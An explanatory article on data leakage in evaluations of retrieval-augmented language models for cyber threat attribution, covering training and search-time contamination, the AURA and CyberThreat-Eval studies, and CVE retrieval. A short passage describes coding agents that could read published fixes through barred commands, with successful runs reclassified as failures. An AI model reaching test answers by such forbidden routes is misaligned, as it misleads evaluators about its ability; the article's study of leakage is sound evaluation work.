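# Data leakage when testing retrieval-augmented language models on past cyber threat incidents

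## Threat reports, retrieval and the ways an answer can leak

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is collected and analysed information about attackers, their tools and their attacks. Security companies and government agencies publish most of it as reports, which over two decades have grown into a large public record of who attacked whom, and how. Researchers testing whether a language model can do an analyst's work take their questions from this record because the answers already exist. However, the answers are also online, and many of the systems under test are retrieval-augmented, meaning they fetch documents and give them to the language model before it answers. Such a system may fetch the answer to a test question. Data leakage is any route by which a test's answer reaches the system when the testers assume it does not.

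### What a threat report contains

A threat report is a prose document, often a company's blog post or a PDF, about one attack, campaign or group. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,308 reports averaging 2,905 words.

The most concrete details in a report are indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), from the US standards institute NIST, gives as examples the IP address of a server that controls infected machines, a suspicious domain name, a web address that leads to malicious content, the hash of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. A file hash is a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, so in practice a hash identifies one exact file.

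Reports also describe attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The NIST guide defines a tactic as a high-level description of behaviour, a technique as a more detailed description within a tactic, and a procedure as more detailed still. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, phishing is a technique for doing it, and sending harbour clerks a spreadsheet from a hijacked colleague's account is a procedure. Analysts usually code techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each one an identifier (phishing is T1566). According to *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive attackers' habits are, reports that include these identifiers typically list them in a table at the end. Most reports don't include them. After removing duplicates, Suarez-Roman and colleagues found indicators in 66.8% of their reports but listed TTPs in only 15.9%. A report can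 still describe a technique in plain words without giving its identifier.

The rest is closer to a narrative, covering the victims, the likely motive, a timeline, the names of the malware and often a culprit. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) deals with turning reports into structured data. In its collection, 75% of reports mention at least one piece of malware and 54% mention a threat actor.

Naming the group or state behind an attack is called attribution. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), an early set of CTI tests for language models, describes it as abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of incomplete facts. Analysts weigh the indicators, the TTPs, the political context and earlier attacks, but attackers share tools, change their habits and lay false trails. *ARBITRA* (2026) cites the Olympic Destroyer operation of 2018, which analysts attribute to the Russian group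 Sandworm. The attackers built their malware to resemble that of North Korea's Lazarus Group. The accepted culprit of a past attack is therefore a published judgement, and a test that uses it as the answer measures agreement with whoever published it. The name can also vary. The SolarWinds campaign went by at least four vendors' labels (UNC2452, NOBELIUM, Dark Halo and SolarStorm) before analysts settled on a common attribution.

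### Why test cases come from old reports

A better test would start with raw evidence, as analysts do. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes the work between that evidence and a finished report. Analysts pick the attacker's traces out of noisy logs, translate the behaviour into a standard vocabulary, add context such as attribution, remove details that would expose the victim, and convert the result into a format that others can use. They publish the finished report but almost never the evidence behind it, and where raw data does exist, it has no labels marking which events matter.

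Researchers therefore build test questions from published reports. For the attribution task in CTIBench, Alam and colleagues took 50 vendor reports that each blamed a named advanced persistent threat, or APT (a capable and patient attacker, often working for a state). They replaced the names of the group and its campaigns with placeholders and asked models to identify the group. This is a sensible way to build a test with little effort, but the question and the answer come from the same document, which is usually still on the vendor's website with the group's name in it.

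### How a retrieval-augmented system finds its documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) begins with a knowledge base, a stored collection of documents. The system first splits each document into chunks, because a model can take in only so much text at once and most of a long report is irrelevant to any particular question. A badly placed cut can separate "the group" from the sentence that identifies the group. To reduce this risk, designers let neighbouring chunks overlap. Rani and Shukla (2025) used an overlap of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in *AURA*, an attribution system that they tested with web search switched off.

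Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores the vectors so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, use the same embedding model for the question as for the chunks, then look for the chunk vectors nearest to it. A common measure of nearness, and the one in AURA, is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *c*,

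$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the question has the vector *q* = (3, 4) and the knowledge base holds two chunks, *a* = (4, 3) and *b* = (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity between the question and a chunk is the sum of products divided by 5×5 = 25. For *a* this is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and for *b* it is (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.60, so *a* ranks first. Doubling *a* to (8, 6) would not change its similarity, because cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors.

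The system adds the *k* best chunks to the prompt, where *k* is a number the designer picks. In Cadet and colleagues' system, the prompt gives the model the role of a cybersecurity analyst, states the question, briefly describes the network and then lists the chunks, each with the name of its source file. It ends with an instruction to answer from the evidence or say that there is too little of it.

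Some systems can also search the live web. In AURA, a separate agent judges whether the retrieved chunks are relevant, and if they are not, the system rewrites the query and searches the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides web search into two operations: a search, which returns ranked links with short snippets, and a visit, which opens and reads a chosen page.

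Cosine similarity measures how closely a chunk resembles the question, not whether it gives the answer away. When a question is made from a report, the text that most resembles it is quite likely to be that report. Other things equal, a better retriever will therefore be better at finding text that leaks the answer.

### Four routes for one answer

In an invented example, someone emails port operators a fake berth schedule in March 2026. The attachment installs a program that copies shipping documents and sends them to the domain berth-plan.example. On 14 April a security company publishes a report on the attack. The company names the program BILGEPUMP, lists the domain and a dozen file hashes, and attributes the attack to Copper Wren, a group it has followed since 2023. In May a second company, which calls the same group Slate Otter, publishes its own report. Researchers later make a test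 item from the April report. They keep the indicators, the techniques and the dates, delete the group's name, and ask a model which group carried out the attack.

The answer may already be in the model's memory, a problem called training contamination. If the model was trained on web text from the summer of 2026, that text probably included the April report, perhaps in several copies, and the domain name alone might be enough for the model to produce "Copper Wren". Testers guard against this by choosing cases from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Alam and colleagues did so for part of another CTIBench task, on identifying techniques. The date to compare with the cutoff is that of first publication, not that of the attack. The April report would be missing from the training data of a model with a cutoff of 31 March, even though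 the attack came earlier. The same model could still draw on reports about Copper Wren from 2023 to 2025, but it would be odd to call that leakage, since any competent analyst would know them too.

Even if the cutoff is safely early, the name can still come in through the knowledge base. Someone may have forgotten to remove the April report, or removed it but left a copy. Suarez-Roman and colleagues first removed duplicates by comparing file hashes, then matched titles, years and vendors and found 547 more, which often differed only in layout, images or page footers. The May report is another source of leakage. It describes the same domain and the same malware, but a filter that deletes every chunk containing "Copper Wren" will miss it because it uses the name Slate Otter throughout. *CTIFoundry* (2026) instructs AI agents to collect and merge intelligence on one threat that is scattered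 across several vendors' reports, possibly under different names. That is good practice for an analyst, but in this test it leads the agent to the answer.

Neither precaution helps when the system can search the live web. The system puts berth-plan.example into a search engine and the April report comes up, possibly with the culprit in the snippet, so it may not even need to open the page. Indicators make unusually good search terms because a hash or an odd domain name has few innocent matches on the web. *From IOCs to Regex* (2026), on automating the use of reports in security operations, observes that exact-match lookup handles some indicators better than pattern matching does. If the researchers had built their item in early April from a victim's own logs, a search would have found no report until the 14th. From that day the item would have leaked, even though the test had not changed.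 Search-time contamination is leakage through documents that a system retrieves during the test, from a knowledge base or from the web. Those documents may contain anything from a useful hint to the answer key.

Deleting a threat group's name from a report can still leave other clues to its identity in the test input. In *AthenaBench*, the successor to CTIBench, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a report on APT28 that loses the name but keeps the phrase "the Russian GRU hacking group". They had people check every item for slips like this, but their sample item, whose answer is APT41, still lists three malware families and several full domain names.

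This is not obviously a fault, since analysts do attribute attacks by malware and infrastructure, and a list of techniques alone seldom points to anyone. Even after adding the identifiers found in reports, *Kitten or Panda?* found techniques specific to a single group for only 14.7% of groups. Without BILGEPUMP and the domain, the port item may be impossible to answer. A clue that was never in the original evidence is more clearly a fault. Researchers often use a language model to turn a report into a structured list, and the model can add things that the report doesn't contain. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found that theirs returned indicators and TTPs that the reports did not list. They concluded that it had looked up the malware's hash on VirusTotal, a public malware database.

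A clue also needs something to connect it to a name. "BILGEPUMP" helps only if the system has a record of who uses it, whether in its training data, in its knowledge base or on the web. This makes the routes hard to study one at a time. A closed-book test, in which the model gets the question and no retrieved documents, rules out the knowledge base and the search engine. But a correct answer could still come from sound reasoning about techniques or from a remembered link between BILGEPUMP and Copper Wren, and the score would be the same in both cases.

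### Evidence in one test, answer key in another

Whether the April report counts as a leak depends on what the testers say their score measures. If they present it as the ability to work out who is behind a new attack from its technical traces, the report is a leak, because it contains the answer and a system that reads it hasn't demonstrated that ability. The report is fair evidence if the score measures how well a system finds and digests public reporting. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) includes a deep-search stage whose findings can feed into a drafted intelligence report. Blocking the April page there would remove a source that a good system should find.

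Dammu (2026) writes in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, a dissertation on testing AI systems that look things up, that for such systems "retrieval is part of the intended capability", so an evaluation has to separate legitimate evidence gathering from unintended access to the benchmark's own material. In ordinary question answering, that material is often easy to recognise because it is a copy of the dataset that someone has posted online. It is harder to recognise in threat intelligence, because the vendor's report that contains the answer is a genuine source, written for defenders before a researcher built a question from it.

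Dates help decide which documents a test should allow, but they don't settle every case. An analyst on duty in March 2026 could have read a 2025 report on Copper Wren's preference for fake port documents, so an attribution test can fairly allow it. The same analyst could not have read the April or May reports. But suppose a respected researcher had posted on 20 March that the attack looked like Copper Wren's work. A working analyst would have seen the post and used it, and it contains the answer. A test of realistic casework should probably include the post, but a test of independent reasoning should exclude it.

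Researchers disagree about how to give a system realistic access to information without giving it the answer. Some switch web search off and accept that the test is less like the real job. Others leave it on and try to keep the answer out with date filters, blocked sites and checks of the search logs. Some give every system the same fixed set of saved documents, and others look for new or unpublished cases, where there is no report to find yet.

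## The case for switching web search off

Switching web search off makes the test less like an analyst's job, but it removes the easiest way to find the answer. The case for doing so is stronger in threat intelligence than in most fields, because indicators are good search terms and searching for them tends to turn up pages that name the culprit. Rani and Shukla switched web search off when they tested AURA in June 2025.

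### A file hash works as a search query

In October 2022, a group that the security company Trend Micro calls Pawn Storm, also known as APT28, emailed a small document-stealing program to embassies and other high-profile targets. The program had no control server. It uploaded the stolen files to a free file-sharing service and made a short link to each one through TinyURL, so investigators had no attacker's server or domain to trace. Trend Micro's analysts wrote that anyone who found the program on its own would struggle to link it to a known group. They were able to link it to Pawn Storm because they knew how it had reached its victims, and they published its SHA-256 hash in the same sentence as the group's name.

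A test item made from that passage would be hard for an analyst but trivial for a search engine. Given the hash and a description of the program, a system with web access can search for the hash's 64 characters and read the name, since a page that contains them is almost certainly about that program. Without web access, the system has to reason from behaviour that doesn't point to anyone in particular. Most test questions don't include such a distinctive search term. A question about when a bridge opened, for example, shares its words with thousands of pages, and the system has to work out which of them to trust.

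A search for an exact string, such as a file hash, fails on the smallest mismatch. A file's SHA-256 hash differs from its MD5 hash, so a search for one will miss a page that prints only the other. An analyst with a freshly captured file may well find nothing. But a researcher who builds a test item from a published report copies the string from that report, so a search during the test is almost certain to find a match, which real analysts get only some of the time. The strongest reason to switch search off is that a test with search on could therefore overstate performance on new attacks, even if the system searched exactly as an analyst would.

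Rani and Shukla name two of their test reports, a Trend Micro report with "Pawn Storm" in its title and Antil and Singh's *A "Naver"-ending game of Lazarus APT* (2022), written for the security company Zscaler. Search results that showed only titles would reveal both answers, because each title names the threat group.

Blocking the original reports would not be enough, because other sites repeat their contents. A worked example in the AURA paper comes from *TURNING AID INTO ATTACK* (2025), in which the threat intelligence company CYFIRMA describes a fake Indian postal website and attributes it, with medium confidence, to the Pakistani group APT36. The news site GBHackers retold the story in *Pakistan APT Hackers Weaponize malicious IndiaPost Site to Target Windows and Android*, which has the attackers' domain and the name APT36 on the same page.

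Some public databases are also built for this kind of lookup. The *ThreatFox IOC Database* (2026) from abuse.ch gives each indicator its own entry, and the entry for one domain first seen in March 2026 lists the malware as ClearFake. ClearFake is a program, not a group, so a system would still have to identify the culprit, but that takes only one short step if a single group uses the program. If search is switched off, the tester doesn't have to find and block every copy and every database entry.

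### How AURA gets from evidence to a name

Rani and Shukla, of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, designed AURA (Attribution Using Retrieval-Augmented Agents) to divide attribution among several agents. An agent here is a language model that has one job in a larger system, often with a tool for doing it.

AURA takes in TTPs, indicators, details of malware and other tools, and the timing of events. A raw list of hashes and technique codes would match the prose of threat reports poorly, so one agent rewrites the input as a better query. Another agent judges whether the retrieved chunks are relevant. If it accepts them, they go to an agent that names a group and explains the choice in plain language, so that an analyst can check the reasoning. If it rejects them, AURA uses web search results instead.

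This design is reasonable for daily use. A knowledge base goes out of date once people stop adding to it, and an analyst facing a group that first appeared last month needs newer information. Because of the relevance check, AURA searches the web only when its own documents seem to have nothing useful.

In the APT36 example, the input includes the two file hashes, the IP address and the domains that CYFIRMA lists at the end of its report, all of which come from the attack. It also includes three malware names, Crimson RAT, Poseidon and ElizaRAT, that do not come from the attack. CYFIRMA mentions them in a general profile of APT36, after attributing the attack to the group, and the fake postal site installed a different program. An investigator working from the evidence alone would not have had these names. A model with web search could look up each one. Even without search, the names narrow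 the suspects to groups known to use that malware, and the knowledge base may well list those groups.

### Why a held-back report sends AURA to the web

Rani and Shukla collected 2,229 public threat reports. They put 2,199 into the knowledge base and held back 30 for testing, so that AURA could not retrieve the report a question came from. Removing those reports was necessary, but it also makes a web search more likely. The held-back report is the document most similar to its own question, so without it the remaining chunks are a worse match, and the agent that checks relevance is more likely to reject them. A rejection starts a web search, which can retrieve the held-back report.

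Suppose the knowledge base has plenty on APT28 but nothing on the program that stole documents from embassies. The retriever returns chunks about the group's phishing emails, its attacks on Outlook, and other groups' document stealers. The relevance agent might reasonably rate none of them as relevant to this program. AURA would then search the web with a query that could include the hash, and Trend Micro's report would likely be among the results. The system would then read the answer it is being tested on, even though every component worked as designed.

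Leakage would also affect some cases more than others. When the knowledge base covers a case well, AURA would not search the web and would have to reason from older documents. It would search when the knowledge base covers a case badly, so leakage would mostly distort the results for those cases. They should be the hardest ones, and the ones where success would best show how AURA handles an unfamiliar attack.

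Rani and Shukla switched the search agent off during testing because the test reports were on the public web, and a live search could have returned the attribution along with the evidence. They regard the resulting score as conservative, but that is true only if nothing leaked in another way, and the stored reports may overlap with the test reports.

Switching search off also takes just one configuration change, and readers can understand it without studying a list of blocked sites. It keeps the test the same when the web changes. If a new article about the APT36 case had appeared halfway through an evaluation with search on, the models tested afterwards would have had an easier task than those tested before.

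### Nineteen correct out of thirty

Rani and Shukla tested AURA with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. AURA named the right group in 19 of 30 cases (63.33%) with GPT-4o and 16 of 30 (53.33%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two decimal places overstate the precision, since each case is worth 3.33 percentage points.

A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the test can support. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when there are few cases, collects all the true success rates that would be reasonably compatible with the observed one. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* cases it is

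$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For GPT-4o, *p̂* = 19/30 and *n* = 30. The top of the fraction comes to 0.697 ± 0.184 and the bottom to 1.128, which gives an interval from 45.5% to 78.1%. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 36.1% to 69.8%. So AURA with GPT-4o might get slightly under half of such cases right, or more than three quarters. Even this assumes that the 30 reports are like a random draw from the attacks one cares about. The interval covers the luck of the draw and makes no allowance for leakage.

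The results also do not establish that GPT-4o was the better model. Of the same 30 cases, GPT-4o solved 19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16. The evidence for GPT-4o would be strongest if it solved every case that Claude solved and three more. Even then, if the models were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that the same model solved all three of the cases on which they differed.

The scoring rule, pass@3, makes the figures harder to interpret. A case counts as solved if at least one of the system's three attempts names the right group. AURA can therefore get full credit for giving three different names if one of them is right, even though an analyst would not know which to believe.

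This leaves a wide range of possible performance on a single attempt. Thirty cases at three attempts each make 90 attempts. If GPT-4o was right all three times on each case it solved, 57 of the 90 were correct, or 63%. If it was right only once on each, 19 of the 90 were correct, or 21%. A rough middle case is to assume that every case is equally hard and every attempt independent. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in three is

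$$1-(1-p)^3$$

Setting this equal to 0.633 gives *p* ≈ 0.28. The true figure is probably higher, because real cases differ in difficulty and a model's attempts resemble each other. Still, the result does not establish that AURA is right 63% of the time.

Pass@3 is another reason to switch search off, because finding the original report in one of three attempts would be enough to solve the case. If a search turned up the report in 40% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the system would find it at least once in 78% of cases.

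Rani and Shukla also give two more lenient scores, one for having the right group among the top two candidates and one for getting the right country. Neither can be lower than the score for naming the group outright. The country score is useful because governments often care more about which state was responsible than about a vendor's label for the team, but it is also easier to do well on without any real analysis. In Antil and Singh's case, the attackers posed as Naver, the South Korean search engine, and as South Korean security companies. A system could guess North Korea from the choice of victims, without any information about Lazarus.

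### Checking the dates

Switching search off does not prevent training contamination, so a test also needs a date split, with every test report newer than the model's training cutoff. Readers can check whether AURA's split meets this requirement for the reports that the paper names.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data runs to April 2024 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to July 2024. Zscaler's blog dates Antil and Singh's report to 26 April 2022, before all three cutoffs, and CYFIRMA published its report on 25 March 2025, after them.

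Trend Micro's report is a little harder to date. It covers a phishing campaign that ended on 11 December 2023, so it cannot be older than that. The security company Cyware listed it on 31 January 2024 in *Pawn Storm Uses Brute Force and Stealth Against High-Value Targets* (2024). The January edition of *Threat Trend Report on APT Groups* (2024), from the South Korean security company AhnLab, also includes the findings among the month's main events. January 2024 is therefore a fairly secure date for the report.

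| Report | Published | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antil and Singh, on Lazarus | April 2022 | Before cutoff | Before cutoff | Before cutoff |
| Trend Micro, on Pawn Storm | January 2024 | After cutoff | Before cutoff | Before cutoff |
| CYFIRMA, on APT36 (worked example) | March 2025 | After cutoff | After cutoff | After cutoff |

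The split failed for the Lazarus report because all three models could have read it in training. The AURA paper's reference list dates that report to 2024, which may be why it was included in the test set. For the Pawn Storm report, the split held with GPT-4o but failed with both Claude models. For the APT36 example, it held with all three.

This shows that the dates were not a reliable safeguard, but not how much they mattered. Only two of the thirty test reports are named, and the other 28 may all be recent. A model also may not have memorized a report published before its cutoff. GPT-4o solved three more cases than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though only Claude's training data could have included the Pawn Storm report. This faintly suggests that memorization was not the main factor, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in so many other ways.

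### What a search-off score leaves unmeasured

Rani and Shukla's reason for disabling web search is sound, but it rests on what a search could have found. They did not run AURA with search on, so they have no figure for how often a search would have found it or how much that would have raised the score. GPT-4o missed 11 cases, so if search could only help, leaving it on would have added between 0 and 37 percentage points.

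A second run on the same 30 cases would have narrowed this down. If search had corrected six of the 11 misses without changing any of the 19 successes to misses, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time. Someone would still have had to read the retrieved pages to see whether the higher score came from pages that revealed the answer or from legitimate background information.

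The test also measured a different system from the one Rani and Shukla designed. AURA falls back on web search when its knowledge base doesn't cover a case, and they don't say what replaced that search when the relevance agent rejected the stored chunks. AURA may have used the rejected chunks anyway, answered with no documents (which would make part of the evaluation a closed-book test), or declined to answer and been marked wrong. The explanation for the 11 misses depends on which it did. If it mostly declined, they reflect gaps in the stored documents more than poor reasoning.

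Antil and Singh's investigation shows what such a system loses. They began with attacks on South Korean targets and, with Dropbox's help, obtained the email addresses behind the attackers' Dropbox accounts. In a blog post, another security company, Prevailion, had connected one of these addresses to earlier phishing under Naver's name. Prevailion had also identified an IP address that the same attackers used, and one domain linked to that address was navercorpservice.com.

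Antil and Singh then turned to passive DNS, a historical record of which domains pointed to which IP addresses. It showed that navercorpservice.com had pointed to two other addresses in autumn 2021. One of them had recently hosted a domain that Google's threat analysts attributed to Lazarus. In January 2021, the other had hosted a different domain that both Google and the security company ESET had tied to the same group. Antil and Singh concluded from these overlaps that Lazarus was also behind the new attacks.

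Almost every step in that chain was a lookup, usually in a public source, and an analyst without web access could hardly have done it. Antil and Singh believed that nobody had yet published an attribution for these attacks, so their searches weren't leakage. They found scattered facts and connected them. A system that searches for the same indicators today can skip that work, because their finished report now comes up along with the older pages.

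Switching search off blocks legitimate lookups as well as those that reveal the answer. Less is lost if the knowledge base contains the older posts from Google and Prevailion, because AURA could then follow part of the trail offline. It still could not query passive DNS or find a post that nobody had stored. A search-off test doesn't measure the ability to follow such a trail, which may be what a team deciding whether to buy a tool like AURA most wants to know about.

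Researchers who test coding agents face a similar choice, because their tasks often come from real software faults whose fixes are public. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) barred its agents from fetching web pages. This meant the agents could not follow links included in some task descriptions, but the team judged the risk of leakage to be the greater problem. Because the fix might also be visible in a project's history, the team barred two commands that display it. When an agent's settings could not block these commands, the team searched the logs and changed successful runs to failures if they had used either command.

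AURA's figures are also becoming outdated. Newer models have superseded all four that Rani and Shukla tested. Roboflow, a computer-vision tools company, marks GPT-4o as deprecated on its *GPT-4o* page and suggests GPT-6.1 Sol instead. There seems to be no later version of the study and no published rerun with current models.

A rerun would need new test reports as well as new models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer recent, on public information up to July 2025, later than all three reports in the table. Anthropic's documentation also gives January 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The APT36 report of March 2025 falls between these dates, so the model might remember it well, vaguely or not at all, and a cautious tester would have to treat it as seen.

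## The case for leaving web search on

Threat analysts routinely search the web, so few teams would deploy an assistant that can't. Testing with search off therefore measures a system that hardly anyone would use. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) found that 90% of the organisations surveyed collect external data, while 64% use internal sources. The 90% figure doesn't measure web searching, because external data can include paid feeds as well as public web pages, but it does suggest that most teams spend much of their time on other people's findings.

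Tests with search off also don't measure how well a model decides what to look for and what to believe, which is difficult even for professionals. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten threat hunters read fake threat reports generated by GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model. They judged the fakes true about as often as they did genuine reports. Ten people is a small sample, but an assistant that trusts whatever it finds could do harm, and a test with search off would not reveal the problem.

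### How CyberThreat-Eval scores a search

Researchers at Microsoft and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology based *CyberThreat-Eval* on the daily work of a threat intelligence team, whose analysts typically need several hours to analyse the incident in one article. The test follows the team's workflow of triage, deep search and report drafting. The researchers criticise earlier tests for using multiple-choice questions, because analysts almost never pick a culprit from a list of options.

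Triage means deciding which articles deserve attention. The model has to accept or reject each of 488 expert-labelled articles and give those it accepts a priority from 1 to 5. Working from short summaries, GPT-4o accepted 99% of the articles that the experts had accepted, but the experts had accepted only 36% of the articles it chose. These rates imply that GPT-4o accepted about 273 articles and the experts about 99.

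In the deep-search stage, the model starts from one of 55 articles, each about an incident, and searches the web for pages that add to it. A second language model compares each retrieved page with the starting article and decides whether the page has new, concrete information, such as a date, a malware name, an actor or a piece of analysis. The score is the average number of pages that pass per incident.

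GPT-4o processed 6.22 pages per incident, of which 3.54 passed. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 3.00 of 4.93 passed. For two models with extra training on security data, only 0.38 of 1.75 and 0.22 of 1.25 passed. The researchers suggest that these two searched less because they already knew more. That might explain why they processed fewer pages, but not why a smaller share passed, because the judge compares each page with the starting article, not with the model's knowledge.

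This scoring rule rewards finding sources much more than judging them. A page of invented details would pass, since the judge doesn't check whether new information is true. Five news sites that repeat the same new fact would count five times, because the judge never compares the retrieved pages with each other.

The drafting stage covers indicators, TTPs, and written accounts of the culprit and the root cause. Only 28% of the techniques GPT-4o listed were right, and it found 23% of those the experts listed. A language model graded the written accounts from 1 to 5. For accuracy, GPT-4o scored 3.5 on how an attack happened but only 1.5 on who was behind it. o3-mini scored 4.6 and 3.7, but the 3.7 looks like a copying error, because o3-mini's published scores on all six grading criteria for the culprit match those of a retrained GPT-4o to within 0.001.

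The team's system, the Threat Research Agent, searches Bing and Google as well as private databases. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy score for identifying the culprit from 1.5 to 2.7. The gain can't be attributed to search alone, because the system also checks technical details against VirusTotal and includes expert advice in its prompts. In a case about hijacked MikroTik routers, the system found that many of the devices shipped with a blank administrator password, which the human analyst had missed despite reading several articles. All of these models are now old, so the scores are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what current systems can do.

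### One incident under two tasks

In mid-December 2024, attackers began exploiting an unknown flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that gives staff remote access to a company's network. Ivanti disclosed the flaw on 8 January 2025 as CVE-2025-0282, its identifier in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CyberThreat-Eval* uses the incident as a worked example, starting from a news article that doesn't name a culprit.

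Five web pages show how the same material can be fair evidence in one task and a leaked answer in another. The most detailed, *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025), is from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It describes the attackers' commands and malware and attributes the activity to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group. The Record's news story, *Chinese spies targeting new Ivanti vulnerability, Mandiant says*, repeats the link to China and connects the malware to UNC5221's earlier attacks.

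An article published eight months before the incident (The Hacker News, 2024) covered earlier attacks on Ivanti devices and reported that a group called UNC5337 had used a set of malware named SPAWN. It added that Mandiant had medium confidence that UNC5337 and UNC5221 were the same group. The remaining two pages don't name a culprit. One is Ivanti's notice confirming that attackers had exploited the flaw. The other is *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure, and ZTA Gateways* (2025), which gives advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA on finding and repairing affected devices.

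Suppose researchers also turn the incident into an attribution test. They give the model the flaw, the attackers' commands and the malware, including SPAWN, and ask which group was responsible. The correct answer is UNC5221.

| Page | In deep search | In the attribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and colleagues, January 2025 | Fair, and the best find of the five | Leaked answer |
| The Record, January 2025 | Fair, adds the link to China | Leaked answer, at second hand |
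| The Hacker News, April 2024 | Fair, adds the malware's history | Fair, since an analyst could have read it before the attack |
| Ivanti, January 2025 | Fair, though perhaps with little new | Fair |
| CISA, January 2025 | Fair, adds steps for hunting and repair | Fair, but links to Mandiant's report |

All five pages are fair to use in deep search. The starting article doesn't name a culprit, so a system that missed Mandiant's report would produce a worse draft. In the attribution test, the same report lets the system skip the reasoning that the score is supposed to measure.

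The April 2024 article is the best argument for leaving search on. According to The Record, Mandiant linked the new attacks to China because only Chinese campaigns against Ivanti devices had used the malware before. A system that finds the article and makes the same connection has reasoned much as Mandiant's analysts did, from evidence that was public before the attack. With search off, it might not have the evidence linking SPAWN to the group.

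Sorting pages by date would not reproduce the table, because Ivanti, CISA and Mandiant all published on 8 January. A date filter would either remove the two harmless pages along with the report or let all three in.

Mandiant also changed the report after publishing it. TechTarget noted that the first version did not specifically attribute the new attacks to UNC5337, although it tied SPAWN to that group. On 17 January, Mandiant updated the attribution to UNC5221, and it has since merged the two groups. The page at the same web address therefore contained a strong hint in the first week and the full answer after that.

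Other investigators were less sure. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, saw overlaps with UNC5337 but lacked the evidence to confirm that it was the same group. One of the experts who reviewed the Threat Research Agent's output called the case tricky because it could be attributed to Silk Typhoon, another Chinese group, but only with medium confidence, and praised the output for explaining this well. A test with search on can give credit for explaining such uncertainty, whereas accepting only "UNC5221" treats a disputed judgement as settled.

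### Retrieval and threats newer than the model

A model can't remember a vulnerability discovered after its training ended, so retrieval should help most with new threats. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Borah, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One question set had 466 true-or-false statements about particular vulnerabilities, with context retrieved from CVE entries, mainly from 2024. The other had 103 multiple-choice questions about general types of software weakness, which change much more slowly.

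They began with basic retrieval by similarity of meaning. They then built a hybrid that also scores documents for shared keywords, giving extra weight to rare words. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a document *D* gets

$$\text{score}(D)=\alpha\,s_{\text{keyword}}(D)+(1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{meaning}}(D)$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In the last version, a document gets an extra 1.0 if it contains the exact CVE number in the question. Since the formula alone can't give more than 1, no document without the number can outrank one that has it.

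| Setting | Statements about vulnerabilities | Questions about weakness types |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.2% | 85.4% |
| Basic retrieval | 57.6% | 86.4% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 62.5% | 92.2% |
| Hybrid plus CVE matching | 72.7% | Not tested |
| Context prepared by hand | 82.8% | Not tested |

Without retrieval, the model answered "false" to every statement, so its 59.2% score is just the share of statements that were false and overstates its knowledge. Basic retrieval scored slightly lower. The full system scored 13.5 percentage points higher than the model without retrieval, and about three quarters of that gain came from matching the CVE number. On weakness types, which were probably in the model's training data, hybrid retrieval added only seven correct answers out of 103.

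The model still got about one statement in six wrong when people had prepared the context for it, so failure to find the right entry explains only some of its errors. Some of the marking is also questionable. In one case the model rejected a statement that a flaw affected Firefox for iOS. Borah and colleagues count this as an error and blame the messy formatting of the retrieved text, but the entry names Focus for iOS, a separate Mozilla app, so the model may have been right.

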